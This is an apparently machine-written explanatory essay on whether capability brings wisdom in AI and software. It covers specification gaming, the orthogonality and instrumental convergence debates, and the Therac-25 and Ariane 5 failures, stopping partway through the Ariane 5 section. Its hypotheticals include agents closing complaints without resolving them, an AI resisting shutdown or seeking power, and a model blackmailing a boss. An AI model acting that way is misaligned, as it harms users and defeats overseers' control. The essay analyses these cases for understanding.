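# Do capability and wisdom go together in software and AI? The evidence from software failures and AI research

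## What capability, wisdom and safe objectives mean

Computers have become steadily better at the tasks people give them. Two separate questions are whether they have also become more sensible and whether a very capable AI system would pursue the right things. Software engineers, psychologists and AI researchers have answered these questions differently. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because words like "clever" and "wise" have several meanings.

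Microsoft Excel, for example, turns the text "MARCH1" into the first of March by default. That suits most users, but MARCH1 was also the symbol for a human gene. Geneticists knew by 2004 that Excel would garble about 30 gene and protein names in this way, according to an article in The Conversation. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) found wrongly converted names in about a fifth of the genomics papers that came with gene lists in Excel files. The committee that names human genes eventually renamed 27 of them in a year to avoid such errors, the Progress Educational Trust reported, and MARCH1 became MARCHF1.

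Nothing in Excel had broken, and it is a capable program by any ordinary measure. Capability is how well a system achieves results on the tasks people give it, whatever those tasks are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly, but adds that competence holds "in specific conditions". This qualification matters because AI systems often do better in tests than in ordinary use. A system's capability also varies from task to task. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2026) points out that skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things in people, but often doesn't in AI systems. She cites researchers at Apple who added an irrelevant detail to school arithmetic problems, such as five of the kiwis in a basket being rather small. All the models they tested in 2025 did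 substantially worse.

An objective is what a system's behaviour tends to bring about or maximise, which may differ from what its makers intended. A system does not need wishes to have an objective; a thermostat has one. An objective is safe if a system could pursue it very competently and still do no serious harm. A weak system with an unsafe objective may do little damage, but a more capable system with the same objective can be dangerous. Misalignment is a mismatch between a system's objective or behaviour and what its makers or users intend.

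Wisdom, or judgement, means choosing sensible aims and means under uncertainty. It includes knowing one's limits and knowing when to stop or ask.

### The right program and the program built right

Software engineers had terms for problems like Excel's trouble with genes long before modern AI. A specification is the written or coded statement of what a system should do. Lecture slides from UC Irvine quote a 1984 article by the software engineer Barry Boehm that distinguishes verification from validation. Verification checks whether the product of each phase of development meets the requirements from the phase before. Validation evaluates the finished software. The slides summarize verification as "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?"

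Excel's date conversion passes verification because the code does what its programmers meant it to do. Whether it passes validation depends on whether the user is an accountant or a geneticist. Boehm's formal definition of validation is a comparison of the finished software with its *requirements*, while the informal question is about what people need. If the written requirements leave out a need, a team can do both checks carefully and still ship the wrong product. Somebody has to go back to the users to find the omission, because more skilful coding will not reveal it.

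With modern AI there is a further gap, because nobody writes the model's behaviour down as instructions at all.

A language model is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple calculating units, with numerical "weights" that set the strength of the connections between them. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the network enormous amounts of text with the next word missing. The network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and a separate program then adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable. In Mitchell's example, the network should assign a high probability to "deserved" and a very low one to "grapes" after "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has broad information but no particular tendency to follow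 instructions.

Post-training gives it that tendency. Developers train the model further on chosen examples and then apply reinforcement learning, in which each output the model produces receives a score, called a reward. Training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring kinds of output become more frequent. The score may come from people who choose between answers, or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly.

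Either way, the reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes two things that can then go wrong. In goal misspecification, the stated objective is itself an imperfect proxy for the intended one. A typical result is specification gaming, where a system satisfies the measure but defeats its purpose. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a goal that fits its training data but carries over wrongly to new data. Mitchell describes a simple relative of goal misgeneralisation in a network that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. The network was highly accurate, but it relied partly on rulers, which doctors had often placed beside malignant lesions and not beside benign ones. This could happen even if every label in the training set was correct, because the photographs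 fitted both the rule the researchers intended and one based on rulers.

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a memory and a computer's files, so that it can take a series of actions with little supervision. A person can check a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent's mistake may take effect before anyone looks.

### Three failures that look alike

"Clever but unwise" loosely describes at least three different failures. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to clear a backlog of customer complaints, and by the next morning the backlog is gone but the company is in trouble.

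The agent may have misunderstood the instruction and taken "clear" to mean "delete". Or it may have had the wrong objective. Perhaps its training had rewarded closing complaints, so it closed them, although it would have said, if asked, that the company wanted satisfied customers. The remaining possibility is that it had the right objective but showed poor judgement. In that case, it tried to settle every complaint fairly, but guessed at the facts and paid large refunds without checking with anyone.

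The manager sees an empty queue in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A clearer instruction cures the misunderstanding. It does nothing about the wrong objective, because the agent could already state what the company wanted and this did not govern what it did. Poor judgement calls for something else again, such as a limit on refunds or training that makes the agent more likely to check. ("Understand" is shorthand here. A system understands a wish, for this purpose, if it can reliably state or predict what the person wants. Nothing follows about its inner life.)

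*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) draws a similar distinction. It defines misalignment as a system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent, and a mistake as a system causing harm it did not know would follow. In the paper's example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and burns it out. One remedy the paper lists for mistakes is making the system more capable. Its main remedies for misalignment are better oversight in training and security measures that treat the system as an untrusted insider.

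Shah and colleagues draw the line between mistakes and misalignment a little differently from ordinary usage. They use "knowingly" very broadly, to cover a bias the model has learned as a kind of instinct, and even a model whose training has led it to sincerely believe that some harmful action is good. Many people would call that last case a misunderstanding. Shah and colleagues also have no separate category for poor judgement, so the agent with the refunds made a mistake if it did not foresee the harm and was misaligned if it did. They say their categories overlap and leave things out.

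### Wisdom as the management of one's own thinking

Psychologists have given more attention to poor judgement and its opposite. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) draws on that work to define wisdom in a machine by its function, which is to deal successfully with intractable problems, those that calculation alone cannot settle. A problem can be intractable because it involves a conflict between values that share no common scale, or because the choice will change what the chooser wants. The possible outcomes may be impossible to list, or may depend on tiny differences in the starting conditions. The process that produces them may be changing, or the situation may be unlike anything experienced before. A best answer may also exist but take an impossible amount of computing to find.

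On this account, people cope with such problems using two layers of strategy. The lower layer deals with the problem itself. It consists of rules of thumb and of stories about what causes what, which people use to predict how a situation will unfold. People have many of these, and they conflict. For example, "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both sound advice. People therefore also need an upper layer, metacognition, which is the monitoring and managing of one's own thinking. They use it to find the information a strategy needs, choose between strategies that disagree, and check whether the result makes sense.

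One of their examples is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who cannot explain a patient's symptoms. She recognises that she does not understand them (intellectual humility) and turns to a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better (perspective seeking). She considers whether something unusual about this patient makes the colleague's experience less useful (context adaptability), then accepts his view (epistemic deference). Johnson and colleagues add two more processes: imagining several ways events might go, and balancing the interests of people who want different things. All six processes guide how Daphne uses her general knowledge of hearts, but do not add to it.

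Johnson and colleagues define metacognition in a machine as the ability to model its own computations and use that model to improve later ones. For example, a machine might estimate the chance that its answer is wrong, then use the estimate to decide whether to give the answer, look something up or ask. In the version of their paper published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026, they credit current models with rudimentary forms of this ability, such as judging whether a step in an easier mathematics problem leads in the right direction. They also list failures, such as inventing an answer instead of admitting ignorance. They think ordinary training may not be enough to fix these failures, because it scores a model's output and not the reasoning behind it. A model could learn to copy a wise person's decisions without acquiring the habits of thought that produced them.

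Wisdom of this kind is hard to separate from capability. Johnson and colleagues call wisdom a suite of *abilities*, so someone could argue that a sufficiently capable system would be wise by definition. The usual reply would be that tests of capability mostly use tasks with a right answer, while wisdom is for problems that lack one. That distinction works for Daphne's dilemma but less well for confidence, because a researcher can check quite precisely whether a system is right nine times in ten when it reports 90% confidence. The line between the two terms is partly a matter of choice, and anyone who reports that capability and wisdom rise together or diverge has to say where they drew it.

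Wisdom also requires more than metacognition. Most psychological models of wisdom include concern for others and for the common good, as the 2026 version acknowledges. A successful swindler knows his own limits, plans for contingencies and sees matters from his victim's point of view. Johnson and colleagues suggest that even self-interest will often favour the common good when the same people deal with each other repeatedly or when reputations are at stake. That may well be so, but it doesn't cover one-off dealings that nobody sees. An agent can therefore manage its own thinking well and still have an unsafe objective.

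Even so, Johnson and colleagues think training AI systems in wise reasoning may be more promising than giving them the "right" values, because people disagree about values and change them over time. They give the example of a bias toward inaction, by which a system should by default not act if it is unsure whether an action would be harmful under one of several conflicting human norms. The rule depends on the system recognizing its own uncertainty, so they want metacognition to regulate it. It also gives poor guidance in an emergency, when doing nothing is harmful.

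### How strong a claim, and what would test it

Samuel Johnson, the lead author, illustrated the general idea in the University of Waterloo's *How to make wise AI systems* by saying that nobody would give the nuclear codes to a toddler, even if the toddler were the smartest person in the world. The comparison is apt, but it leaves open whether AI systems would gain judgement as they develop, as toddlers generally do. People who say that cleverness does not guarantee good judgement may be making any of three claims, and evidence that would settle one can be useless for another.

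The most modest claim is *separability*, which holds that capability and wisdom can exist without each other. One clear case would establish it, as would a sound argument that such a case is possible. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, is a claim of this kind about objectives. Narrow machines are enough to show that capability at a single task can exist without wisdom. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could not give advice on anything else. People dispute whether capability and wisdom could still be separate in a system with general abilities that understands human wishes too well for its failures to be explained by ignorance.

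*Insufficiency* is the claim that capability does not by itself produce wisdom. This is a causal claim, so the two can still rise together if something else, such as deliberate training or customer demand, makes systems wiser. The natural test is to increase capability, hold everything else fixed and see whether wisdom increases too. Such comparisons are hard to find among commercial models, because a developer's newer model usually differs from the older one in its safety training as well. A single blunder by a capable system is weaker evidence for insufficiency than it may seem, because a defender of the opposite view can always reply that wisdom arrives at some higher level of capability.

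The strongest claim is *independence*, which says that capability and wisdom are unrelated in practice, or even that one tends to fall as the other rises. Testing this statistical claim requires measurements of both traits across many systems. Collections of disasters cannot provide them, because people write up failures and not uneventful days. The test of judgement must also measure more than capability. If a test of caution requires expert knowledge, knowledgeable models will score well on it even if they are reckless. The answer may also differ between aspects of wisdom. For example, a new model could judge its own uncertainty more accurately than the last one but also be more willing to act without permission.

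Proving independence would also prove insufficiency, at least for the range of systems measured, but proving insufficiency would not prove independence. A firm finding that more capable systems show better judgement would refute independence but not separability. It would not settle insufficiency until someone worked out what caused the improvement.

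## Philosophical arguments about intelligence and goals

Philosophers can argue, without building anything, that capability and wisdom are separable, because one possible case would be enough to prove it. Their best-known argument, the orthogonality thesis, concerns goals. The usual wording comes from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's examples are deliberately pointless, such as a machine that exists only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to make as many paperclips as possible.

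Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. This is close to capability and leaves out much of what people admire in a clever person. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that and says only that such a man could still be an excellent planner, which would make him capable but unwise.

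Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that "more or less" any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal. The qualifier allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid and could alter itself would not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also says in a footnote that the thesis is about what is logically possible and does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent machine a particular goal.

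The thesis draws partly on the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, learning more facts will never by itself give a machine a new final goal. But Bostrom thinks the thesis could hold even if some beliefs do motivate people on their own. An extremely intelligent machine might never acquire those beliefs, or it might have desires strong enough to override them. It might even be so unlike a human mind that it steers events towards a goal without having anything that corresponds to a belief or a desire.

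### Swapping the goal in a simple machine

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, offers a design in which the separation is easy to see. The machine considers each action *a* open to it. For every possible outcome *o*, it estimates P(*o* | *a*), the probability of that outcome if it takes the action. A utility function U gives each outcome a number that represents how much the outcome counts for or against the goal. The machine multiplies the two and adds up the results:

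EU(*a*) = Σₒ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The total is the expected utility of the action, and the machine picks the action with the highest total.

Suppose a machine controls a sluice gate on a swollen river above a village. Its makers set its utility, U, at +10 if the village stays dry and −10 if it floods. The machine predicts a 10% chance of a flood if it opens the gate and 70% if it keeps the gate shut. Opening the gate scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8, and keeping it shut scores 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−10) = −4. Now suppose someone flips the sign of U, maliciously or through a typing error, so that a flood counts as +10 and a dry village as −10.

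| Action | Chance of staying dry | Chance of flooding | Expected utility with U | Expected utility with −U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the gate | 0.9 | 0.1 | 8 | −8 |
| Keep it shut | 0.3 | 0.7 | −4 | 4 |

The original machine opens the gate and the altered one keeps it shut, although both make the same predictions and compare actions in the same way. Flipping the sign of U flips the sign of every action's total, so the action that ranked best now ranks worst, however many actions there are.

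Making the machine more capable does not repair the mistake. Suppose a better search procedure finds two more plans. Opening the gate a day early would cut the chance of a flood to 1%, while shutting both the gate and the overflow channel would raise it to 95%. The original machine opens the gate early, and its expected utility rises from 8 to 9.8. The altered machine shuts both the gate and the channel, and its expected utility rises from 4 to 9. The better search procedure has therefore made the original machine safer and the altered machine more dangerous.

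All this assumes that U is a separate component that can be replaced without changing anything else. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong calls the thesis trivially true of such machines, but most of his argument is about the harder cases of neural networks, evolved programs and human beings, which are not built that way.

### Armstrong's three steps

In an earlier draft of *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong informally described the idea he was challenging as the instinct that a smart enough AI "would figure out the right morality and everything will be fine". He wanted people who believe this to argue for it instead of assuming it.

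Stuart Armstrong concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent whose goal is to be inefficient cannot stay highly efficient for long, and no agent could function if it took twenty years to check what its goal was. He therefore excludes goals that are too complex to use or that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He argues that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any of the remaining goals.

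The first step is about what could exist in theory. Computer scientists have defined an ideal agent called AIXI, which learns about its surroundings and maximises whatever reward signal its designers specify. No real computer could run it, but Armstrong imagines an agent like AIXI, with some goal G, trying to design a practical machine that would pursue G in our world. If it could succeed, such a machine is possible. Someone who thinks that no intelligent machine could have goal G will say that the designer would fail. Armstrong replies that this person must also believe that a human society would fail to build the machine, even with a million years, huge resources and a strong wish to build it. They must also believe that a well-resourced society would fail if it tried to achieve G itself, since a society can count as an intelligent agent too. Given the things societies have devoted themselves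 to, this is hard to believe of most goals.

Armstrong then considers machines of roughly human ability that people could build. He assumes that people able to build AI could build one with a goal similar to any that a person has ever had. Human goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and more widely still if one includes what people do under threat or for pay. A gunman can make someone put great effort and ingenuity into almost any task without changing that person's intelligence. Armstrong suggests building the equivalents of gunman and victim into one system, with a simple component that measures progress towards a goal G and punishes an intelligent component whose overriding goal is to survive. The whole system would then pursue G intelligently, although G is not the intelligent component's own goal.

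Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable at the third step, to superhuman machines. People would have to create such a machine by some process, perhaps one in which AI systems repeatedly improve themselves, and that process might not be able to reach every goal. He calls this limit *incompleteness* if large categories of goals are out of reach, and *convergence* if every superintelligence people design ends up with one of a few goals.

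Armstrong thinks it very unlikely that highly intelligent machines would converge on the same goals. Designers would generally try to prevent this because they want the machine to keep the goal they gave it, so convergence would have to happen despite the efforts of everyone who foresaw it. He quotes a question from a 2012 online discussion, *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, about how good a chess computer would have to get before it started trying to feed the hungry.

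He also imagines an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. Anyone could connect it to a machine of ordinary ability with goal G. In the formula, the Oracle would supply P and the ordinary machine would supply U, and together they would make a superintelligent agent with goal G. Anyone who denies that this could work has to say that nobody could build an Oracle. That would be odd, since any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions.

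Armstrong admits that these arguments are weaker against incompleteness. He also proposes a committee of human-level machines to supervise the superintelligence, but this fails if the superintelligence can fool any committee. He claims only to have made the thesis more likely for machines that people could build, not to have proved it.

### Would a very intelligent machine discover morality?

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is correct, a sufficiently intelligent being might discover what is worth pursuing and then pursue it. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023), argues that a machine millions of times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. According to the post, such a machine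 would have to master mathematics, whose truths also cannot be observed directly, so it would be strange if it failed only at morality. The post also argues that being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser is no reason to expect one, since people can just as easily imagine a brilliant reasoner who rejects evolution. It concludes that the orthogonality thesis has roughly even odds of being true.

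The same post opens with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's complaint that anyone who accepts the thesis in practice can no longer regard education as a way to make people morally better. A follower of Hume can answer that education can improve people who already care about others by showing them whom their actions affect. It might do nothing for a machine that starts without such concern.

The usual reply to the moral realist is that an agent can know what is right without doing it. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, lists three things the realist needs: there must be an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn it, and learning it must compel the agent to act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three parts, and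 the combination cannot be more probable than the least probable of them. To show why the third part matters, Häggström imagines a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to win at the board game Go. It could work out that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments, but this would not stop it, because the commandments have no bearing on how many games it wins.

A moral realist can insist that a fully rational being would be moved to act morally. Bostrom grants this for the sake of argument but replies that a machine might be superb at planning while lacking whatever else full rationality requires. This reply protects the orthogonality thesis only by limiting it to planning ability, and it leaves open whether a machine with human-like reasoning of every kind would also lack moral motivation.

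Even if the realist's hope came true, the outcome might not be good for humans. Häggström cites a case from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A perfectly moral machine might then convert all available matter, including people, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

Häggström, following a suggestion of Armstrong's, pictures a machine's goal as a point that may move over time. The point could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if the Tall Order holds. Between these positions, there might be a moderate number of resting places, some much better for people than others. Designers would then have less freedom than Bostrom supposed, and they would need to start the machine's goal near a good resting place.

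### Two meanings of intelligence

Even if the orthogonality thesis is true, it may not support the usual conclusion that AI could threaten human survival. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument for that conclusion. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and its second is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon are willing to accept both premises, but think they use "intelligence" in different senses. The first premise is about *general* intelligence, which is like the human kind but greater, while the second is about *instrumental* intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal. If they are right, the conclusion does not follow from the premises.

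Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of intelligence throughout the argument. If it means general intelligence, the thesis looks doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, and a machine that surpassed people in everything should be able to do so too. The danger looks doubtful if it means instrumental intelligence, since programs that play Go better than any human already have plenty of that and threaten nobody, because they process only what happens on the board. A dangerous Go program would have to reason about more than the game. It would have to recognize, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon see no good reason why a system capable of such thoughts could not also conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go.

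Häggström answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A system that is good at reaching goals in many environments will look beyond the board, because some of the most effective means are there. It could also reflect on its final goal, but its only standard for judging whether another goal would be better is its present one. A paperclip maximiser that considers devoting itself to ecosystems will choose whichever option leads to more paperclips, so it will usually keep its goal. It can consider the idea that keeping promises is better than breaking them, but if "better" means "leads to more paperclips", it will reject the idea as false, much as an intelligent person rejects the idea that the moon is made of green cheese.

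An example from Müller and Cannon supports Häggström's position. They contrast a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. The general thinks more broadly than the soldier, but her goal is still to win the war, and she never asks whether the war is worth winning.

Häggström's answer repairs the logic of the risk argument, but it depends on the machine having a stable final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser could not come to see that ecosystems matter more and change its goal. Häggström replied that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. By that reasoning, no machine that changed its mind on moral grounds could count against the thesis, and Häggström concedes that his position is somewhat circular. He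 also considers it debatable whether humans have final goals. The same doubt applies to a neural network whose makers never wrote a goal into it.

The practical disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable instrumental system could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly. They deny that this risk has anything to do with superintelligence.

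### When goals and intelligence affect each other

Other critics accept that odd combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, but deny that the two are as independent as the word "orthogonal" suggests. One reason is that an intelligent agent may find it useful to change its own goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe a machine that wants a person, Alice, to treat it well and promises her a reward if she does. Once she has treated it well, the machine gains nothing by giving her the reward. Alice foresees this, so she does not believe the promise and treats the machine badly. The machine would serve its original goal better by rewriting its utility function, where Alice can see it, so that breaking a promise would greatly reduce its utility.

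Whether a machine sees and takes such opportunities depends partly on its intelligence, so its goals are no longer independent of its intelligence. Miller and colleagues suggest that fierce competition among many such machines could push them towards nearly the same utility function. They offer this as a counterexample to a *strong* orthogonality thesis, on which nearly any intelligence and goal can go together in *any* environment. It does not refute the *weak* thesis, that nearly any such pair can go together in *some* environment. They accept that the full thesis applies to a machine far more powerful than everything around it, since it has no need to win anyone's trust. A harmful goal would also matter most in that situation.

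A reviewer of the paper's published version doubted that the machine needs to change its goal even in the bargaining cases. Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows the policy that would have been best to adopt in advance. Such an agent could, at least sometimes, keep its promise to Alice without changing its utility function.

Another reason for doubt is that the sluice-gate machine's method takes a great deal of computing, as *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) points out. The machine works out the consequences of every option afresh each time. Developers often avoid this by training a system to go straight from a situation to an action, without planning at each step. A gate controller trained this way might in effect have learned "open when the river is high". It would have no separate U to flip, and what it learned for one reward might work very badly for another. It may also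 never have learned facts that its original reward made irrelevant, such as where the overflow channel is.

This is a good reason not to treat the numerical example as a picture of how most trained systems work. It is a weaker objection to the thesis itself, because someone who wanted a controller that floods villages could train one from the start, perhaps just as easily. The hard part is keeping one system flexible enough to serve any goal. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky defends a different "strong form", the claim that creating an intelligent agent with a strange goal involves no difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal. He says that if an alien offered people a million dollars for every paperclip, they would have no special trouble working out how to make lots of them. That is plausible for people, who already know a great deal about the world. The example does not show whether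 training tends to produce such all-purpose knowledge alongside an arbitrary goal.

A more recent objection denies that highly intelligent systems can keep knowledge and values apart. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the two evolved together in living things. An animal's senses already pick out food and danger and ignore most of the rest, so it never builds a neutral picture of its surroundings before deciding what it likes. Heylighen thinks that any intelligence in the real world needs something similar, because there are far too many possible courses of action to examine. Even in chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are 30⁶⁰ sequences, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸. Values reduce the number by marking what is relevant. On this view, a machine with one rigid goal and no other values could not narrow its options enough to act effectively.

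Heylighen argues that language models avoid this problem because they learn human values along with human knowledge. People who write about factories do not propose feeding humans into them, so in Heylighen's view, a model that has learned to continue such writing would never suggest it when asked for a paperclip factory.

Heylighen is surely right that an intelligent system needs some sense of what is relevant, but that doesn't show it needs humane values. Chess and Go programs became superhuman without examining every sequence of moves, and the sense of relevance they acquired in training serves only to win games. Heylighen could reply that board games are closed worlds and that the open world demands much more. But Armstrong's examples of people working under threat or for pay are evidence against that reply. An employee can use a lifetime of value-laden experience to help a company achieve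 something the employee doesn't care about.

Heylighen's claim about language models is more promising when read as a prediction about what training on human writing tends to produce, because researchers can test it. He accepts that systems exploit badly chosen rewards, that users can get around a model's safeguards, and that a model trying to help someone keep a job might blackmail the boss unless its developers train it not to. Given these concessions, a system trained on a great deal of writing about ethics could still have unsafe objectives.

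### From possibility to probability

The risk argument also needs a reason to think that strange goals would lead to dangerous behaviour. Bostrom's reason is the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for AI disempowering humanity requires a strong version of this thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes one. A critic can therefore accept Bostrom's claims about orthogonality and still reject the conclusion about risk.

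Some writers infer more from the orthogonality thesis than it supports. After describing the thesis, the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) states that beneficial goals "will not emerge automatically as the system gets smarter". That may be true, but it is a causal claim, a version of insufficiency. If a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, it follows only that beneficial goals *need not* emerge. They might still emerge regularly in systems trained in certain ways.

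Developers choose an AI's training data and rewards, and they can reject models that behave badly in tests. Because they don't pick goals at random, the fact that only a tiny share of all conceivable goals would suit human beings does not show that an advanced AI will almost certainly have a bad one. Armstrong expects designers to aim at a narrow range of goals, though he warns that they may miss, or may succeed and then realise that they wanted something else. For designers, he says, the orthogonality thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

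In 2012, Bostrom wrote that a machine with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. This is an engineering claim about which machines are likely, and it could be false even if the orthogonality thesis is true. The thesis shows at most that a very capable system with a harmful objective is possible. The probability that a particular system has one depends on how people train, test and select it, which are not part of the argument for the thesis.

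## What accident investigations found in conventional software

Unlike the hypothetical machines in the arguments about orthogonality, the systems that accident investigators study were built, tested and relied on. Investigators can sometimes trace a disaster to a few lines of code or a decision in a meeting. Four cases with unusually full reports involve a radiation machine, a rocket, a stock-trading system and an airliner. Skilled engineering organisations built all four, and most of the software worked. What each case shows about capability and judgement depends on whether the program followed its specification, and whether the fault lay in the code, in an assumption behind it or in the organisation that used it. It also depends on whether speed or automation made the harm worse, and whether a more capable program would have avoided it.

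### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a machine for treating cancer with radiation, made by the Canadian state-owned company AECL. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), Leveson and Turner reconstructed what happened from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. No official body investigated the accidents, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, so information about how AECL developed the software is incomplete.

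The machine treated patients with an electron beam or, for deeper tumours, with X-rays, which it made by firing a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen, all within eight seconds.

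The program had begun preparing the machine when the cursor first reached the bottom line. One routine had read the "x" and was setting the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds. It should have checked for corrections the whole time, but a programming error made it stop checking after the first of several short delays. Another routine picked up the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position. The beam was then set for X-rays and the turntable for electrons, and the software did not check that the two matched.

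The doctor had prescribed 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that the patient received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second, on a spot about a centimetre across. The console displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't explain, and a reading that suggested the dose had been too low. The operator could not see or hear the patient, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. The machine often paused for trivial reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed. It fired again as he was getting up to find help. He died of complications five months later. In April another of her patients was overdosed in the same way and died within three weeks.

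AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault after the first accident. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, reproduced it after the second by working through the steps with the operator. The fault appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly, as an experienced operator would. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough.

A different error caused an overdose at Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. While an operator set up a treatment, the program ran one routine several hundred times, adding one to a stored number each time. The program checked the turntable's position only if this number was not zero. But the number occupied a single byte, which cannot hold a value above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press "set" at that moment. The patient should have received 86 rads but may have received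 8,000 to 10,000, and he died in April.

These were plain coding errors, and no sensible specification would have called for either behaviour. It is less clear whether the program departed from its actual specification, because it may not have had much of one. An internal memo at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, complained of an apparent lack of documents specifying the software.

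The older Therac-20 also contained the software error behind the Tyler deaths. At the University of Chicago, fuses and breakers on a Therac-20 tripped whenever a new class of students began using it, sometimes three times a week. Frank Borger, a physicist there, found that the students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions triggered the same bug. It had harmed nobody, because the Therac-20 had separate protective circuits that kept the beam from turning on. AECL had left many such circuits and mechanical interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. The two machines are closer to a controlled comparison than accidents usually provide. The Therac-25 was better by ordinary measures, more compact and more versatile, but without those protections the same bug killed patients.

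AECL also had far too much confidence in its program. Its 1983 safety analysis left out software errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. The analysis put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ but gave no basis for the number. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, the company suspected a faulty switch but couldn't prove it. It redesigned that part of the machine and told hospitals that the change had improved safety by a factor of at least 100,000. When a patient at Yakima developed strange burns that December, the staff did not suspect the machine, and their physicist later cited AECL's figure as a reason.

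Leveson and Turner conclude that correcting one error at a time could never have made the Therac-25 safe, since in complex software "there will always be another bug". The final repairs included a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the program was doing. An FDA official wrote that he could not be certain all the software errors were gone, but was confident that the added safety features would prevent another catastrophe.

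### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 was lost about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software that served no purpose after liftoff.

The rocket carried two identical units that measured its orientation and movement, one in use and the other on standby. Both ran the same software, which came almost unchanged from the earlier Ariane 4. Part of it aligned the measuring equipment before launch. On Ariane 4 this part kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that controllers could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped in its last few seconds. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have software in common.

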